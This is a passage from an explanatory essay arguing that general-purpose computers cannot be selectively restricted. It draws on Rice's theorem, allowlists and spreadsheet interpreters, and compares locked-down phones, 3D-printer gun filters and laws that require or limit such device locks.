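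Doctorow thinks lawmakers went along with this because they can't be experts in everything and rely on rules of thumb, not because they were stupid. One such rule is to ask what else a regulation would damage. Bank robbers escape in cars, but no parliament would regulate wheels to stop them, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A ban on hands-free phones in cars passes this test, whether or not it's a good idea, because a car without one is still a car.

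Doctorow argues that a computer is like the wheel, although it looks more like the car. It has no spreadsheet part that the manufacturer could take out. The request "make me a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets" sounds modest because a computer is a complicated machine, and a spreadsheet or a game seems to be one of its features.

### The argument in four steps

Doctorow didn't number his premises, but the argument runs like this:

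1. Useful computers are universal machines.
2. A universal machine can run any program.
3. Nobody knows how to build a machine that runs every program except the unwanted ones.
4. So every attempt to build one ends in a complete computer with a supervisor installed, which is software that enforces somebody else's rules against the machine's owner.

The last step is about "appliances", such as a box that only streams audio. A blender can't run a dishwashing program because it has only the parts that blending needs, but an audio box usually contains a whole computer, along with software that stops the owner from installing other programs or closing the ones already there. Doctorow gives the example of Sony, which put hidden software on six million audio CDs. The software blocked programs that tried to read the sound files and made the computer conceal that the software was running.

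The computer scientist Ed Felten had made the argument earlier, in a 2002 blog post, Princeton CITP's *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*. He wrote that a designer can build either a general-purpose computer or a device that does only a minute fraction of the interesting computations. "There's no in-between," he added, and asked readers for a way to explain this to people in Washington. His favourite answer, which he published in Princeton CITP's *Kling*, compares a limited-purpose computer to a spoken language that can express only some thoughts.

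### Why no program can check every other program

Doctorow's third premise is only that nobody knows how to build such a machine. Mathematicians have proved that the most obvious design, a checker that reads each program before it runs and refuses the unwanted ones, cannot work for every program.

The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. No program can solve it for all programs. Christopher Strachey (1965), a British computer scientist, published a very short proof of this in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had once explained a proof to him in a railway carriage, but Strachey forgot the details and was left with an uneasy feeling that it must be long or complicated.

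Suppose someone has written a checker that reads any program and correctly answers whether it finishes. Anyone could then write this program, called P:

```
if the checker's answer is "P finishes", loop forever
otherwise, stop
```

P loops forever if the checker predicts that P will finish, and stops at once if the checker predicts that P won't. The prediction is wrong either way, so the checker can't exist. The previous section used a similar trick to show that no LOOP program can interpret all LOOP programs.

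Regulators care more about what a program does than about whether it finishes. A fact about what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, is a semantic property. "Doubles any number" is a semantic property, while "contains the word LOOP" isn't. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always correctly determine whether it has that property.

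To see why, suppose a government wants to ban programs that decode a simple cipher, in which each letter moves one place along the alphabet and "cat" becomes "dbu". A company sells a detector that is supposed to recognise every such decoder. Somebody else has a program Q and wants to know whether it ever finishes, so they write a new program with two parts:

1. Run Q and ignore the result.
2. Decode whatever text the user supplied.

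If Q finishes, the new program moves on to the second part and works as a decoder; otherwise, it never decodes anything. The program's author could therefore find out whether Q finishes by giving the new program to the detector, without running it. This method would work for every Q, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, the detector cannot exist.

The proof also works for other kinds of unwanted program, because any of them can replace the decoder in the second part. It assumes that a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property in question, which is false for a property such as "never decodes anything". *Rice's Theorem* (Keller, 2005) handles such cases by switching to the opposite property, since a detector for one is also a detector for the other.

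### What the theorem covers

Rice's theorem only rules out a procedure that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, anyone can see that a one-line program that prints "hello" isn't a decoder.

The theorem is also about what a program computes, which may not be what the regulator objects to. A program that copies a film does the same thing whether or not the person running it has a licence, so even a perfect detector of film-copying programs couldn't detect copyright infringement.

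Restricting people to a bounded language is of limited help. Rice observed that a similar result holds for much more restricted classes of functions, including those that LOOP programs compute. For instance, a LOOP program can take a number n, carry out n steps of Q, and output 1 if Q has finished by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, and people can run it for any particular n and see the answer. But to know whether it *ever* outputs 1, they would have to know whether Q ever finishes.

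### Are useful computers always universal?

Neither the first premise nor Felten's claim that there is nothing in between is strictly true, because LOOP programs are in between. Restricting a computer to LOOP programs would be little help to a regulator, though, since they can't compute the full Ackermann function, which few people want, but can implement the decoder that the government in the example wants to ban.

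The premise is more convincing as a claim about manufacturing. Buying an ordinary processor and writing software for it is usually cheaper than designing a new chip for every job, so universal machines end up in cars, radios and hearing aids. In *Dead canary in the coalmine*, the notice for another talk, Doctorow called the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature". It may be a law that a universal machine can run any program, but a hearing aid doesn't have to contain a universal machine.

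The second premise is true by definition, apart from limits on memory and time, but it covers only computation. A universal machine can work out the shape of any object, but it needs a printer to make one. Regulators are often worried about the equipment attached to the computer. Radio rules, for example, used to assume that a radio's properties were fixed in the factory, but a software-defined radio can change from a baby monitor to an air traffic control transmitter by loading a different program. According to Doctorow, the American telecoms regulator responded by asking for comments on whether to require all such radios to be inside locked computers.

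### Filters that make mistakes

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a filter that is sometimes wrong. The safest kind rejects any program it can't prove harmless. Agda's check on recursion and the Linux kernel's eBPF checker both work this way, and people tolerate them even though they reject some good programs. Antivirus software is also useful, although *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* mentions that a perfect antivirus program is impossible.

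Several American states are trying to apply filters to 3D printers. A New York law from May 2026 will require 3D printers and computer-controlled carving machines to refuse a job unless an algorithm has examined the file and determined that it wouldn't produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part (New York State Senate, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the software would compare each design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject any that were similar. In September, California's governor signed a bill on blocking technology for 3D printers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

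In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sympathised with the aim of the New York proposal but wrote that it wouldn't work. He called it "the same problem as DRM" (digital rights management, the technology that restricts what people can do with copyrighted files) and cited Doctorow's talk.

The comparison is only partly right, because Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from analyzing a typical print file. The file lists the triangles that make up an object's surface, or the printer's movements, and has no open-ended loops, so a computer can always work out what shape it describes. The hard part is deciding what the shape is for. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that weapon parts can't be detected reliably because they often have the same geometry as other parts, and gives the example of a hand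 drill model that somewhat resembles a weapon.

A proposed Washington State law would not require a 3D printer's weapon-blocking algorithm to have "a perfect success rate", according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*. But even a low error rate can make most refusals wrong when gun parts are rare. Suppose that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that a filter classifies 99% of gun parts and 99% of harmless objects correctly. Out of a million jobs, it would catch 99 of the 100 gun parts and refuse 9,999 harmless objects, so about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes.

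Nobody knows yet how well the real filters will work. Fortune reports that neither state's requirement will start before 2029. New York's could start later, because the law requires no rules as long as its expert group considers the technology infeasible. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that California's main requirement depends on a standard from ASTM, a technical standards organisation, and that existing printers are exempt.

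### Questions with a time limit

The halting problem is unsolvable because, however long a program has been running, it might still finish later. A time limit removes this difficulty. You can find out whether a program turns "dbu" into "cat" within a billion steps by running it for that many steps and checking the result.

Finding out what the program does with every possible text is much harder. There are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 letters, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 600 billion years to try them all. An analyst can often find a shortcut by studying how a program works, but no known shortcut is practical for every program.

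In principle, someone could calculate the answer to any question about a real computer's behaviour, because its memory is finite. If the computer runs without outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. An analyst could therefore run it until it either stopped or repeated a state. But the number of possible bit patterns in even one kilobyte of memory has 2,467 digits.

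A supervisor can monitor a program as it runs and block a forbidden action, such as opening a certain file, before it happens. It then has to check only the next action rather than predict what the program will do. This is why attempts at selective restriction so often end with a supervisor, as predicted in the fourth premise. But a supervisor can enforce only rules about actions it can detect. If a program displays the word "cat", the supervisor can't determine from the display alone whether the program decoded the word or the user typed it in.

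### Counting steps

Rice's theorem applies only to questions about what a program computes, not to how many operations it uses. Keller calls the first kind of question functional and separates it from structural questions, such as whether a machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input.

Van Heusden's subtracting machine and the three-line sed script give the same answers for the sums that both can do, so any rule about what is computed has to treat them alike. But the sed script takes fewer steps, so a rule about the number of steps can allow one and forbid the other.

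Such a rule is also easy to enforce. A computer can count a program's steps and stop at a limit without knowing what the program is for, and a chip could count its own operations in the same way. The limit avoids the halting problem because the computer stops any program that hasn't finished by then.

### Lists of approved programs

An allowlist permits only approved programs to run. Before starting a program, the computer checks whether it is on the list, for example by comparing it with a stored copy or, as many devices do, by checking a digital signature. This check depends only on the program's text, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

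Reviewers still have to decide which programs go on the approved list, but they don't need a method that works for every program. They can examine each program with whatever methods suit it and leave it off if they can't tell what it does. The resulting machine runs only a fixed set of programs and refuses all others, including harmless new ones, so it no longer runs every program except one.

An allowlist can exclude valuable software because it can include only uses that its maintainers already know about or are willing to consider. Doctorow (2012), in *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, recalls that company computers once ran only what the IT department allowed, and employees risked their jobs by bringing in personal computers to run the early spreadsheets VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3. The spreadsheets turned out to be very valuable to the companies that had tried to keep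 them out.

### An approved spreadsheet

The classic objection to allowlists is that an approved program may be an interpreter. The computer checks the interpreter against the list but not the programs that the interpreter runs, because it treats those programs as data.

Suppose an office computer has an allowlist with a single entry, Excel. The administrator has left out all decoding programs, and the computer refuses to start one. A user opens a blank workbook and saves this function under the name `REWRITE`:

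`=LAMBDA(s, n, IF(INDEX($A:$A, n)="", s, IF(ISNUMBER(FIND(INDEX($A:$A, n), s)), REWRITE(SUBSTITUTE(s, INDEX($A:$A, n), INDEX($B:$B, n), 1), 1), REWRITE(s, n+1))))`

The function applies a list of find-and-replace rules to the text `s`. Column A contains the patterns to find and column B the replacements. Starting from row `n`, the function looks for the first pattern that occurs in the text, replaces its first occurrence, and goes back to row 1. When it reaches an empty row, no rule applies, and it returns the text.

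The user now fills in 27 rows. Each of the first 26 deals with one letter of the alphabet, and a `#` marks how far the decoding has got.

| Row | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `#a` | `z#` |
| 2 | `#b` | `a#` |
| 3 | `#c` | `b#` |
| 4 to 26 | the same pattern for d to z | |
| 27 | `#` | (empty) |

The formula `=REWRITE("#dbu", 1)` then works as follows:

| Text | Rule that applies |
|---|---|
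| `#dbu` | Row 4 replaces `#d` with `c#` |
| `c#bu` | Row 2 replaces `#b` with `a#` |
| `ca#u` | Row 21 replaces `#u` with `t#` |
| `cat#` | Row 27 removes the `#` |
| `cat` | None, so this is the answer |

The computer has decoded the message without starting any program except Excel, and the copy of Excel still matches the one on the list. If the user swaps the 27 rows for the adding machine's seven replacements from the first section, the same function adds numbers. A user can write any Turing machine as a list of replacements, so `REWRITE` can run any program that fits within Excel's limits.

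The administrator could also require approval for each workbook, which would close the gap, but then nobody could make a new workbook without asking. Workbooks could be scanned for decoders, but Excel's formulas are Turing-complete, so Rice's theorem rules out a scanner that is always right. If the administrator switched to an old version of Excel without `LAMBDA`, users could still decode a message by copying a formula down enough rows, because decoding takes a predictable number of steps.

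Removing the spreadsheet from the list would work only if no other program on it were an interpreter. Howard (2024) points out in *What Computers Cannot Do* that people unknowingly run interpreters every day in their text editors, web browsers and the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Browsers are especially permissive because they run programs supplied by web pages. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* warns that even a locked-down scripting feature may not be restricted enough.

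Making the unwanted program awkward to write, as `REWRITE` is, does not stop people from using it, because only one person has to write it. When one of Felten's readers suggested something similar, Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *More on the Almost-General-Purpose Language* that some programmer would write a library, a piece of ready-made code that makes the difficult thing easy for everyone else. Similarly, the user who writes `REWRITE` can send the workbook to colleagues, who only have to type in a message. Felten accepted that severe restrictions were possible but thought they would do huge collateral damage.

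The approved program still limits what its users can do. `REWRITE` can decode a message, but it can't install software or take over a printer, because Excel's formulas have no way to do either. It is also much slower than an ordinary decoding program. An interpreter lets users run any blocked computation that it can express, but only with the speed and outside access that the interpreter provides.

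### Whose supervisor is it?

The fourth premise is that the supervisor works against the machine's owner. Doctorow's 2012 talk shows that this doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. He describes two ways to use a security chip that checks which software a computer starts, which he calls "lockdown" and "certainty". In lockdown, the chip comes with a list of trusted signatures, and the owner can't run software without one of them. In certainty, the owner chooses which signers to trust, and the chip reports whether one of them signed the software. Doctorow opposes the first and wants the second in his own computer because it would help him detect spyware.

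Both arrangements use the same technology, but different people control the list. An office computer is more complicated because the company owns it and an employee uses it. A supervisor there serves the owner, and Doctorow thinks users should have some rights against owners too. He acknowledges that aviation and nuclear regulators will probably want the final say over software in aeroplanes and reactors, and that this might do little harm elsewhere because those industries already accept unusually strict inspection.

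### The version that survives

A narrower argument survives these objections:

1. Suppose people can give a machine instructions in a Turing-complete language, either as programs or as documents for an approved program. The machine can then carry out any computation for which it has enough time and memory.
2. No checker can refuse all the instructions that compute some unwanted thing and accept all the others.
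3. Anyone who wants to prevent an unwanted computation on such a machine therefore has to refuse some harmless instructions as well, let some unwanted ones through, or stop people from supplying new instructions at all.

This argument applies only to restrictions on what the machine computes. An administrator who can't keep decoders out of Excel can still limit each calculation to one second, disconnect the computer from the network, or decide who can use it.

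## What locked devices can and cannot prevent

An iPhone contains a general-purpose computer, but Apple decides which programs its owner can install. This is an example of device lockdown, the use of technical limits to let someone other than a device's owner decide which software it runs. Lockdown combines an allowlist with limits on what each approved program can access. An approved interpreter undermines the allowlist, as Excel did on the office computer, but it does not remove the access limits.

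### From the chip to the app

A lock has to begin below the operating system, because an owner who can replace the checking software can also remove the check. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone therefore starts from a small program that includes one of Apple's public keys. The factory writes this program into read-only memory when it makes the chip, and not even Apple can change it afterwards.

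A public key is paired with a private key, which Apple keeps secret and uses to produce a digital signature for a particular file. The phone can use the public key to check that a signature matches a file, but not to make signatures. If even one bit of the file changes after signing, the check fails.

The phone then starts up in steps:

1. The read-only program checks Apple's signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
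2. The bootloader does the same for the kernel.
3. The kernel checks each app before running it.

If the bootloader or kernel fails its check, the phone won't start normally, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

Apps must be signed with a certificate that Apple issued. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that the company verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one. Businesses can write private apps for their own staff, but Apple must confirm each one the first time it runs on a phone. The phone also checks code as it loads into memory, so altering an app after installation doesn't bypass the signature check.

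Even an approved app runs in a sandbox, a walled-off area with its own folder, and can't read other apps' files or change the operating system. To get anything from outside, it has to go through a system service. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* states that many of an app's permissions are part of the signed file. An app can't give itself a new one, because the change would invalidate the signature.

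Macs use much of the same machinery without locking out their owners. By default, a Mac opens a downloaded app only if an identified developer signed it and Apple has scanned it for malware. But owners can turn this check off and run "completely unsigned and untrusted code", according to Apple's security guide (2026). Requiring signatures doesn't by itself determine who controls a device, and Apple made that decision separately for each product.

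### Calculating and acting

The owner of a locked phone can install an approved spreadsheet app that supports recursive formulas and type in the `REWRITE` function and its 27 rows. The decoder will then work just as it did on the office computer, as will any other calculation that fits in the phone's memory.

A formula can calculate by itself, but it needs other software to act on the world. To get a photo, it would have to go through the spreadsheet app, which would have to request the photo from the operating system.

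| Task | What it needs besides calculation | Can the formula do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message that the user types in | Nothing | Yes |
| Take a photo | The camera | Only if the app offers this to formulas and the user has let the app use the camera |
| Send the answer to a server | The network | Only if the app offers this to formulas |
| Read the messages in another app | Files outside the app's folder | No |
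| Unlock files with a key held in a protected part of the chip | The key | No, unless it guesses the key |

Turing completeness does not help with the last task. A formula could in principle try every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

An app's designers can change what code running inside it can do. In Excel for Windows, for example, a formula can do a little more than calculate, because the `WEBSERVICE` function lets it fetch data from a web address.

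iPhones have one restriction that seems to be aimed at calculation itself. The processor marks each area of memory as either writable or executable, and ordinary apps can't have an area that is both. An app therefore can't write new machine instructions and then run them. Apple makes an exception for its Safari browser, which translates the programs in web pages into machine instructions so that they run faster. Other interpreters are slower but still work, because they never ask the processor to execute the user's program directly.

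Isolating apps from one another cannot stop the user from carrying information between them. If a formula in one app decodes a message, the user can read the answer and type it into an email. Isolation works well against software that steals passwords or switches on the microphone, because that software has to act by itself. It cannot prevent harm that comes from the user learning the answer.

### Apple's rules for interpreters

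Apple can't exclude interpreters without excluding web browsers and spreadsheets, so it regulates them through written rules for developers. As of April 2026, rule 2.5.2 of its *App Review Guidelines* forbids apps to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features" of the app. Apps that teach programming may download code in limited circumstances if the user can see and edit all of it.

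Read literally, this rule might forbid opening a colleague's workbook in Excel, because a workbook with `REWRITE` in it adds a feature that Apple's reviewers never saw. Apple doesn't enforce it that way. The rule depends on a distinction between code and data that doesn't exist in a universal machine, so reviewers have to use judgement.

Another rule covers browsers, the most widely used interpreters. Apps that browse the web must use Apple's browser engine, WebKit, unless Apple permits another. Users can run any program that a web page supplies, but usually on an interpreter that Apple wrote and can restrict.

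Emulators are interpreters that imitate a particular machine, such as an old games console. Apple began to allow console emulators in April 2024. In June it rejected UTM SE, an app that imitates a PC and can run old versions of Windows and Linux. It later approved the app. On 1 August it changed rule 4.7 to mention PC emulators, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines for PC Emulator Apps* (2024). Anyone with UTM SE can run a complete unapproved operating system on a locked phone.

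*Allowing iOS PC Emulator Apps to Download Games*, by the software developer and blogger Tsai, quotes the rule's condition that an app may not let the software it runs use the phone's native functions unless Apple has agreed. Apple gave up control over what emulators compute but still controls what they can access on the phone. Windows inside UTM SE can therefore perform any computation, but it cannot get past the emulator to the phone's contacts.

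Reviewers don't always apply the rules predictably. In *2 Months of Identical Copy-Paste Rejections for a Game Emulator*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that Apple had rejected an app for playing games made with RPG Maker, a tool for amateur game designers. Apple cited rule 2.5.2, but the developer says the app downloads nothing and only interprets files the user supplies, just as the approved console emulator Delta does. This is only one side of the dispute, but it suggests that the way an app works does little to determine Apple's decision.

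A more serious problem is that an approved app can behave differently after the review. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED magazine investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. Many of the apps posed as everyday services such as language tuition. Once installed, an app contacted a server, which determined whether the user saw the innocent version or a hidden page for making sexual images from photos of real people. The network had been publishing such apps for around a year.

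A signature check could not have caught this, because the code on the phone was exactly what Apple had approved. Reviewers could have studied the app at length and seen only language lessons, because a server they didn't control decided what the app showed. Apple responded by strengthening its guidelines, but Tsai pointed out that they already banned these apps and argued that app review can't defend against this kind of switch.

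### Android checks the developer

Android has always let people install apps from outside Google's official store (sideloading). Google is now adding a check on who wrote the app. Developers prove their identity to Google and register their apps, but Google doesn't review the content. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search.

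Android developer verification has applied in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand since 30 September 2026. For now, it covers apps from participating app stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with seven app distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. It will extend to every source of apps over the following months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Google says that registered apps already account for over 99% of installations.

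Android phone owners will still be able to install unregistered apps, but only after changing a setting. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps: the owner finds the option in the developer settings, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone, waits 24 hours, and then allows unregistered apps for either seven days or indefinitely. People can also install an app from a computer with Android's developer tools.

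The delay is meant to protect victims of telephone fraud. Forsythe (2026) explains in *Android developer verification* that scammers keep people on the phone and talk them through switching off the security settings. Restarting the phone ends the call and cuts off any remote access, and a day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask somebody. An experienced user has to wait the one day only once, so the restriction hinders scammers far more than everybody else, which is rare.

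Google's evidence that sideloading is dangerous is less clear. In August 2025 it reported finding over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. By the following spring, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Neither announcement explains how Google counted or how many apps people installed from each source, so the figures don't give the risk of installing any particular app. They also can't show how much verification will help. A criminal can use a stolen identity, though needing a new one after every ban makes repeated attacks more expensive.

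The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to register with Google, show government identification and list their apps before they can share them with friends. It also tells phone owners that the change "irrevocably blocks" their right to choose their own software. That claim is currently wrong because of the one-day route. Students and hobbyists can also get free accounts without showing identification, although they can then share an app with at most 50 devices. The campaign's objection to the central register is stronger, because Google keeps the register and could also lengthen or remove the one-day route.

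### How long locks have lasted

Early copy protection worked poorly. Doctorow describes how software companies put deliberate defects on floppy disks, or made customers plug in a device or look up words in a bulky manual. Paying customers resented this because they couldn't make working backups and the device took up a port on their computer. People who copied the software weren't affected, because a programmer had removed the check and shared the altered version.

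Later locks have a mixed record.

| What the lock protected | First sold | First public break |
|---|---|---|
| Films on DVD | 1996 | 1999 |
| Microsoft's first Xbox | 2001 | 2002 |
| Films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | 2006 | 2006 |
| Sony's PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 |
| Apple's first iPhone | 2007 | 2007 |
| Nintendo's Switch | 2017 | 2018 |
| Microsoft's Xbox One | 2013 | None for more than ten years |

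Copy protection on a film fails once one skilled person breaks it, because that person can give everyone else an ordinary copy that needs no unlocking. Four Microsoft engineers made this argument in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England, Peinado and Willman, 2002). Locks on devices such as game consoles don't share this weakness, because each owner has to break the lock on their own machine. The lock still restricts every owner who doesn't take the trouble to do so.

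Manufacturers can repair only some flaws. When hackers find a way into a phone's operating system, the manufacturer can usually send out an update within weeks. But the read-only program that runs first when a device starts can't be changed, which makes it a trustworthy foundation and also makes any mistake in it permanent. Researchers published a flaw of this kind in the Nintendo Switch in 2018 and another affecting several generations of iPhone in 2019. Nintendo and Apple could fix these flaws only in newly made chips.

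A locked device may also last longer when its owners have less reason to break it. The PlayStation 3 originally let its owners install Linux, but Sony left this feature out of a redesigned model in 2009. The first public break came in January 2010. Sony removed the feature from older consoles that April, and a far more damaging break followed in December. The hacking group fail0verflow, which presented the December break, argued that the console had lasted so long because people who wanted to run their own programs could already do so. The dates are consistent with that explanation, but also with the PlayStation having better security than its rivals. Microsoft gave Xbox One owners a way to run their own software in 2016, and that console lasted even longer.

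Locks have also become more expensive to break. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward for reporting a complete break-in method to $2 million. Attackers who pay such sums keep their methods secret and use them on a few chosen people, such as the dissidents attacked through an image format. Because so few people can afford to break the locks, manufacturers still control almost every phone.

A lock can be useful even if it eventually fails. A console maker earns most of its money from a machine in the first several years, so a lock that fails in the tenth year has already protected most of that income. A film studio, by contrast, wants protection for as long as a film sells, and a single failure ends that protection.

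### Laws that require locks

In March 2002, Senator Ernest Hollings introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. The bill would have given electronics makers, copyright owners and consumer groups a year to agree on a standard for copy protection. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, would have written one. The bill would then have banned the sale of any "digital media device" that didn't include the standard.

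The bill's definition of such a device included any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form. Every computer does that, because copying is one of its basic operations. Felten, who also wrote about the almost-general-purpose computer that year, began a running list on his blog of unlikely products the bill would cover.

The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress without a committee vote. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a narrower rule that would have required digital television receivers to obey a "do not redistribute" marker in broadcasts. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2005 because Congress had not given the commission the power to impose it.

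A different kind of compulsory lock succeeded against phone theft. A California law of 2014 required new smartphones to let their owners disable them after a theft, so that a thief couldn't use or resell them. Apple had already introduced such a lock in September 2013, and officials reported that iPhone thefts fell over the next twelve months by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York. Other causes may have contributed, but the lock's task is easy because it only has to establish who is holding the phone, regardless of what programs the phone runs. Some proposals for AI chips include a similar power to disable them remotely.

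The 3D-printer laws that New York and California passed in 2026 fall somewhere between these examples. Unlike the Hollings bill, they leave general-purpose computers alone and put the lock on the printer. A person can still design a gun part on any laptop, but they need a printer that will accept the file to print it.

A filter that stops a 3D printer from making gun parts works only if it recognises those parts and the owner cannot remove it. Many hobbyists' printers run free software that the owner can replace in a few minutes, and people also build printers from ordinary motors and circuit boards, so a filter on these machines is optional. To make it mandatory, the manufacturer would have to sign the software and have the printer verify it at start-up, as phones do, which would also stop owners from installing harmless improvements.

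### Laws that limit locks

Locks have had legal protection since the 1990s. Doctorow traces this to the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, which led countries to ban breaking copy protection and sharing tools for doing so. The American version, passed in 1998, was so broad that people who unlocked their own phones faced legal risk. In 2010 the US Copyright Office, which reviews exemptions every three years, created one that lets phone owners remove restrictions on which apps they can install. Later reviews have renewed it. The exemption doesn't require manufacturers to make their locks breakable.

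Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone. The phone still runs only signed code, and Apple still checks each app for malware and decides who may operate a store. Apple warns in its security guide that the change exposes European users to more malware, fraud and illicit content. It has a commercial interest in that warning because it earns commission on sales in its own store.

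Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computing equipment for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls. It remains in force, and Montana's legislature, which normally meets only in odd-numbered years, has had no regular session since.

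Despite its name, the act doesn't give anyone the right to run their own software on a locked phone, because it doesn't bind companies. It doesn't bind the federal government either, so it would mainly affect state laws, such as the new ones on 3D printers. If Montana passed such a law, a printer owner could ask a court whether it is narrowly tailored when it blocks so many harmless objects. The act covers only "lawful" uses, so the legislature could also ban a particular use first.

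### Who should hold the keys

The best argument for locking down devices is that isolating apps from one another can't protect people from their own mistakes. A fraudster who persuades someone to let a fake banking app read their messages doesn't need to break the phone's security. Apple's security guide defends app review on these grounds. It says the phone's protections are not designed for choices that "a user might be tricked into making", so it helps to keep the fraudulent app out of the app store. The guide acknowledges that review can never be perfect, and says the aim of review is to make widespread attacks too expensive for criminals who want money.

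Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, compared the Mac unfavourably with the iPhone in 2021, when he told an American court that the Mac had a level of malware that Apple didn't find acceptable. He was defending Apple's control over the iPhone's App Store, so he had reason to emphasise the Mac's problems.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, took the malware problem just as seriously in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He called the personal computer "generative", meaning that strangers could add uses its makers had never thought of. He expected viruses to drive people towards "tethered appliances", devices that the manufacturer keeps changing after the sale. He worried that a manufacturer with this power could be ordered to use it.

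In one of his examples, a patent case from 2006, a Texas court found that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed a patent on video recorders and ordered it to switch off recording in most of the machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order. Nobody would have asked for such an order with older recorders, because the company would have had to visit every house to carry it out.

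Events since then have supported Zittrain. In 2017 Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese App Store to comply with Chinese rules. In 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, it removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. In October 2025 it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting the location of American immigration officers, at the request of the US Justice Department. In each case a government had to persuade only one company. The control was incomplete, however. The Hong Kong map still worked as a website, because the phone's browser contains an interpreter that can run code Apple has not approved.

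Doctorow had warned of something similar on ordinary PCs, citing human rights activists who feared that if computers started only signed operating systems, repressive governments would refuse to sign any without surveillance software. He later addressed that danger by distinguishing lockdown from certainty, in which the computer still checks signatures but the owner chooses whose to accept. In Stewart Brand's summary of the 2012 talk, Doctorow says that computers in pacemakers and aeroplanes have to be trustworthy, and asks who decides "who can override whom".

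Letting every owner choose which signatures to trust doesn't solve the fraud problem, since a fraudster can talk an owner into trusting the wrong one. As a compromise, Zittrain proposed dividing a computer into a protected "green" part for important data and a "red" part for experiments, which the owner could reset if something went wrong. Google's one-day delay, another compromise, leaves the final choice with the owner. iPhone owners have no equivalent setting that would let them run a native app Apple has refused.

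## How slow an improvised computer is

The owner of a locked phone can run any program inside an approved spreadsheet app, but the definition of Turing completeness assumes "enough time", which could be a second or a billion years. How long the program takes depends on simulation overhead, the extra time and memory one system needs to imitate another.

### What theory predicts

According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, as *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) states it, all "reasonable" models of computation can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead. If the overhead is quadratic, for example, a job that takes one machine a thousand steps takes another about a million.

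Part of the slowdown comes from memory access. An ordinary computer can go straight to any address, but a Turing machine has to move along its tape, which may get longer as the job goes on. A Turing machine with several tapes can imitate an ordinary computer in quadratic time. *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Dershowitz and Falkovich, 2012) uses this result to prove the extended Church-Turing thesis for sequential, deterministic programs that don't interact with anything while they run.

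The thesis depends on which models of computation count as reasonable, and the literature often leaves this vague. For instance, some models add two numbers of any length in a single step, although real computers take longer to add longer numbers. A stricter version by Slot and van Emde Boas, quoted in *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (2019), also limits the growth in memory use to a constant factor.

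### How Rule 110 became exponentially faster

For years Rule 110 seemed to be far slower than this. The apparent slowness came from the first step in the chain from Turing machines to Rule 110, a 1960s method for imitating a Turing machine with a tag system. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, explain that the method wrote the tape's contents in unary, which represents a number by that many copies of a symbol. For example, 1011 is binary for eleven, so it became eleven symbols. Every extra bit roughly doubles the length, and 40 bits can need about a trillion symbols.

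The method used unary because a tag system can read only the front of its string and has no direct way to pick out, say, the symbol next to a marked one. With unary, it can instead read a bit by testing whether the length of the string is odd or even.

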